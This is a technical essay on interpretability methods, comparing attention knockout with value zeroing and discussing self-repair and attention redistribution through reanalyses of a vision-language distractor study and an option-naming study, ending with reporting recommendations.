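The result depends on which components are frozen. Freezing eight heads that Gong and colleagues' method selected lowered the difference by 0.90, while freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread. Freezing everything after the edit would be too broad, because it would also stop later layers from using the blocked content normally.

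Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that opposition to a signal already exists in the unedited model and that removing the signal releases it. They dispute the idea that backups switch on when something breaks. In four language models that judged whether statements were true, they gradually changed the signal of one or two important neurons from its normal value to the value it would have for the opposite answer. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those pushed against the signal.

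Gong and colleagues found that the backup response grew as they removed more of the three heads, which fits either account. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response flattened when they pushed the signal past its opposite value. Complete removal measures the response at only one strength, so it is useful to test several.

Self-repair may also require more than one path through the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing a set of heads made selected backup heads contribute more, but removing only the direct input from those heads to the backups did not have this effect. Blocking a single connection may therefore trigger less repair than removing a whole head. These studies removed heads and neurons, however, so they do not show how much repair follows from blocking a connection.

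Knockout and value zeroing both remove the contribution $av$, so either edit can trigger a later component that responds to its loss. Knockout also adds $am$, which may strengthen or weaken that response. Any difference between the two results could therefore come partly from unequal self-repair. Repeating both edits with the same later components frozen would test this.

Even value zeroing can enlarge other signals after the edited layer. Most transformers rescale each token's vector before a layer processes it, so removing one contribution can make the rest relatively larger. Gong and colleagues held this scaling fixed and found that the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance. Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to rescaling. Rescaling seems to be a minor cause in these two cases, but neither result covers token-level edits.

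### Distracting images in a vision-language model

*Back to the Question* offers a good test of these methods. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues gave models questions about one image, along with up to five irrelevant images. They ran their knockouts on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 28 layers, using questions from five collections.

They asked each question several times with the answer options in different positions and counted it as correct only if the model was right every time. With five distractors, average accuracy on this measure fell from 70.7% to 51.4%. Naming the relevant image in the prompt did not help. The researchers then used two groups of questions: 2,323 that the model had answered correctly only without the distractors, and 4,118 that it had answered correctly both with and without them.

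| Attention blocked in layers 9 to 17 | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| From all other tokens to the distractors | 56% | 5% |
| From the text after the images to the distractors | 47% | 5% |
| From the final token to the distractors | 3% | 2% |
| From each image to everything before it | 10% | 57% |

Blocking the text's attention to the distractors in the middle layers corrected 47% of the wrong answers (95% interval 45 to 49%). Blocking it in layers 0 to 8 corrected only 19%, and in layers 18 to 27, 7%.

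The paper concludes that distractor content contaminates the model's representation of the text, but the knockout also increased the text's attention to the relevant image.

The published averages suggest this increase was small. With five distractors, about 10 to 15% of the attention from the question's words went to images, and the relevant image received 23 to 39% of that. So the distractors received about 6 to 12% of the total, and the relevant image about 2 to 6%. Under the proportional rule, a knockout would increase attention to the relevant image by roughly 7 to 13%, or 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. Most of the freed attention would go to text.

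These are averages over heads and layers, however, and a few heads may extract most of the information from the images. If a head gives 27% of its attention to the relevant image and 63% to distractors, blocking the distractors raises the relevant image's share to 73%. An increase that large could easily correct an answer, even if the average across all heads barely changes.

Another experiment in the paper replaced the distractors with black images of the same size. With each option order scored separately, five black images lowered Qwen2.5-VL's average accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 13.1 for real distractors. Input length therefore explains little of the loss. But real distractors may also attract more attention than black images and leave less for the relevant image, so this control does not separate the two explanations either.

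A fixed-weight run would separate the effect of removing the distractors' contributions from the effect of redistributing their attention. It should use the same questions and layers as the knockout, and all heads. For each token in the text after the images, the code would set the weights on the distractors to zero after the softmax and leave every other weight unchanged. Zeroing the distractors' stored values would be less suitable because it would also change what later images read from them. A second run would keep the distractors' contributions and enlarge the others by as much as the knockout does.

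| Run | Expected result if lost content explains the correction | Expected result if extra attention explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove distractor contributions, keep other weights | About 47% corrected | Few corrected |
| Keep distractor contributions, enlarge the others | Few corrected | About 47% corrected |

Intermediate results would mean that both causes contribute or that they interact. The researchers should also count how many right answers become wrong in each run, since shrinking the head's output could itself cause errors. With 2,323 questions, the comparison would be fairly precise. If the knockout and the fixed-weight run gave different outcomes on a fifth of the questions, the 95% interval for the difference between their correction rates would be about ±1.8 percentage points.

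As a further check, the researchers could keep the original attention weights and replace the real distractors' values with those from the black images, which have the same number of tokens in the same positions. The head would then receive ordinary values instead of zeros. If this corrected about as many answers as the knockout, the distractors' content would be the likely cause of the errors.

The edit in the last row of the results table stops each image from attending to anything before it, including the first token, which the paper identifies as an attention sink. The loss of 57% of the right answers may come partly from redistributing the attention that normally goes to that sink, so it is weak evidence about information passing between images. Leaving the first token visible would make the comparison fairer.

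The paper also trained the model to give similar answers with and without distractors, which raised accuracy with five distractors to 67.0%. In layers 9 to 17, the trained model gave less attention to distractors and more to the relevant image. This supports the view that attention in these layers matters, but the training, like the knockout, changed attention to the distractors and to the relevant image at the same time.

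### Option names and descriptions

In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) also blocked several other kinds of connection in the same layers, a control that the study of distracting images lacked. They studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among options, each with a short name and a description. A marker token precedes each option, and the model reads the option's score from that token.

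The researchers moved each name onto another option's description and counted how often the model chose the option with the correct name instead of the correct description. They used two sets of options to select which components to test and two other sets to evaluate the edits. The results below are for their main fine-tuned model on 160 questions from the evaluation sets.

| Attention blocked from the markers in layers 14 to 17 | Model follows the name |
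|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| To the option's own name | 19.4% |
| To the option's own description | 90.6% |
| To the question | 75.0% |
| To the text that the question is about | 76.2% |
| To other options | 71.9% |

Blocking attention to the names hardly changed accuracy with the original names (90.0%, compared with 90.3% without blocking), so the edit did not simply damage the model.

The question is a particularly good control because it receives a lot of attention. In the middle layers, an average of 27.4% of the markers' attention went to the question, while only about 12.3% went to their own names even in the layers where names received the most. Blocking the question therefore probably freed more attention than blocking the names, but it did not change how often the model followed the name. This suggests that redistributing a large amount of attention in these layers is not enough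 to produce the result.

The control doesn't show whether extra attention to the descriptions helped. Blocking the question increases the attention weights on the name and the description by the same factor within each head, so their ratio stays the same. Blocking the name removes its weight and increases the description's. The average increase would be only about 14%, but one head in layer 16 gave 74.8% of its attention to the name, so blocking the name there would make the description's weight about four times as large. Removing the names' contributions without rescaling the other weights would show how much this increase mattered.

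Another experiment supports the main finding without a knockout. The researchers copied the markers' vectors from a run with the original names into a run with the swapped names. On the option sets used for selection, copying after layer 15 restored 41% of the difference in scores, and copying after layer 16 restored 90%. Copying the name tokens' vectors became less effective over the same layers. This is good evidence that information about the names reaches the markers around layer 16, but it does not measure redistribution in the knockout.

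Redistribution is also less of a problem for another of their conclusions. They trained a version of the model to rely on descriptions, and it followed the name only 11.2% of the time. Blocking attention to the descriptions raised this to 55.9%. The larger attention weights may have strengthened the name's influence, but they could not have created information about the name, so the model must still have been reading it.

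The controls also show why a lack of effect needs careful interpretation. Blocking the markers' attention to the text itself in all 28 layers left accuracy at 90.3%. The model presumably needs that text to answer, so the information must have reached the score by another route, perhaps through other tokens or the two extra layers that follow the main network. The experiments used synthetic questions and one type of model, with inputs averaging about 100 tokens.

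### What to report

A reader needs the following details to judge how much redistribution could have affected a result:

- The exact edit, as a formula or code, including whether the remaining weights are rescaled and what replaces the blocked value.
- The blocked tokens, the queries and heads that lose access to them, and whether the edit also applies to newly generated tokens.
- The edited layers, how the researchers chose them, and whether they tested the final choice on separate examples.
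- The blocked attention weight in each head, with its spread as well as its average. If one head gives the token no attention and another gives it 90%, the average is 45%, which suggests that the other weights grow 1.8 times. In the second head, they grow tenfold.
- The main recipients of the freed attention and the lengths of their value vectors.
- The controls and what they match, such as the number of tokens, the number of connections or the attention weight. The results should include answers that an edit makes worse as well as those it corrects.
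- The size of each edit's effect and an interval for the difference between the edits on the same examples. Several versions of one question should stay together in this calculation, because they are not independent examples.
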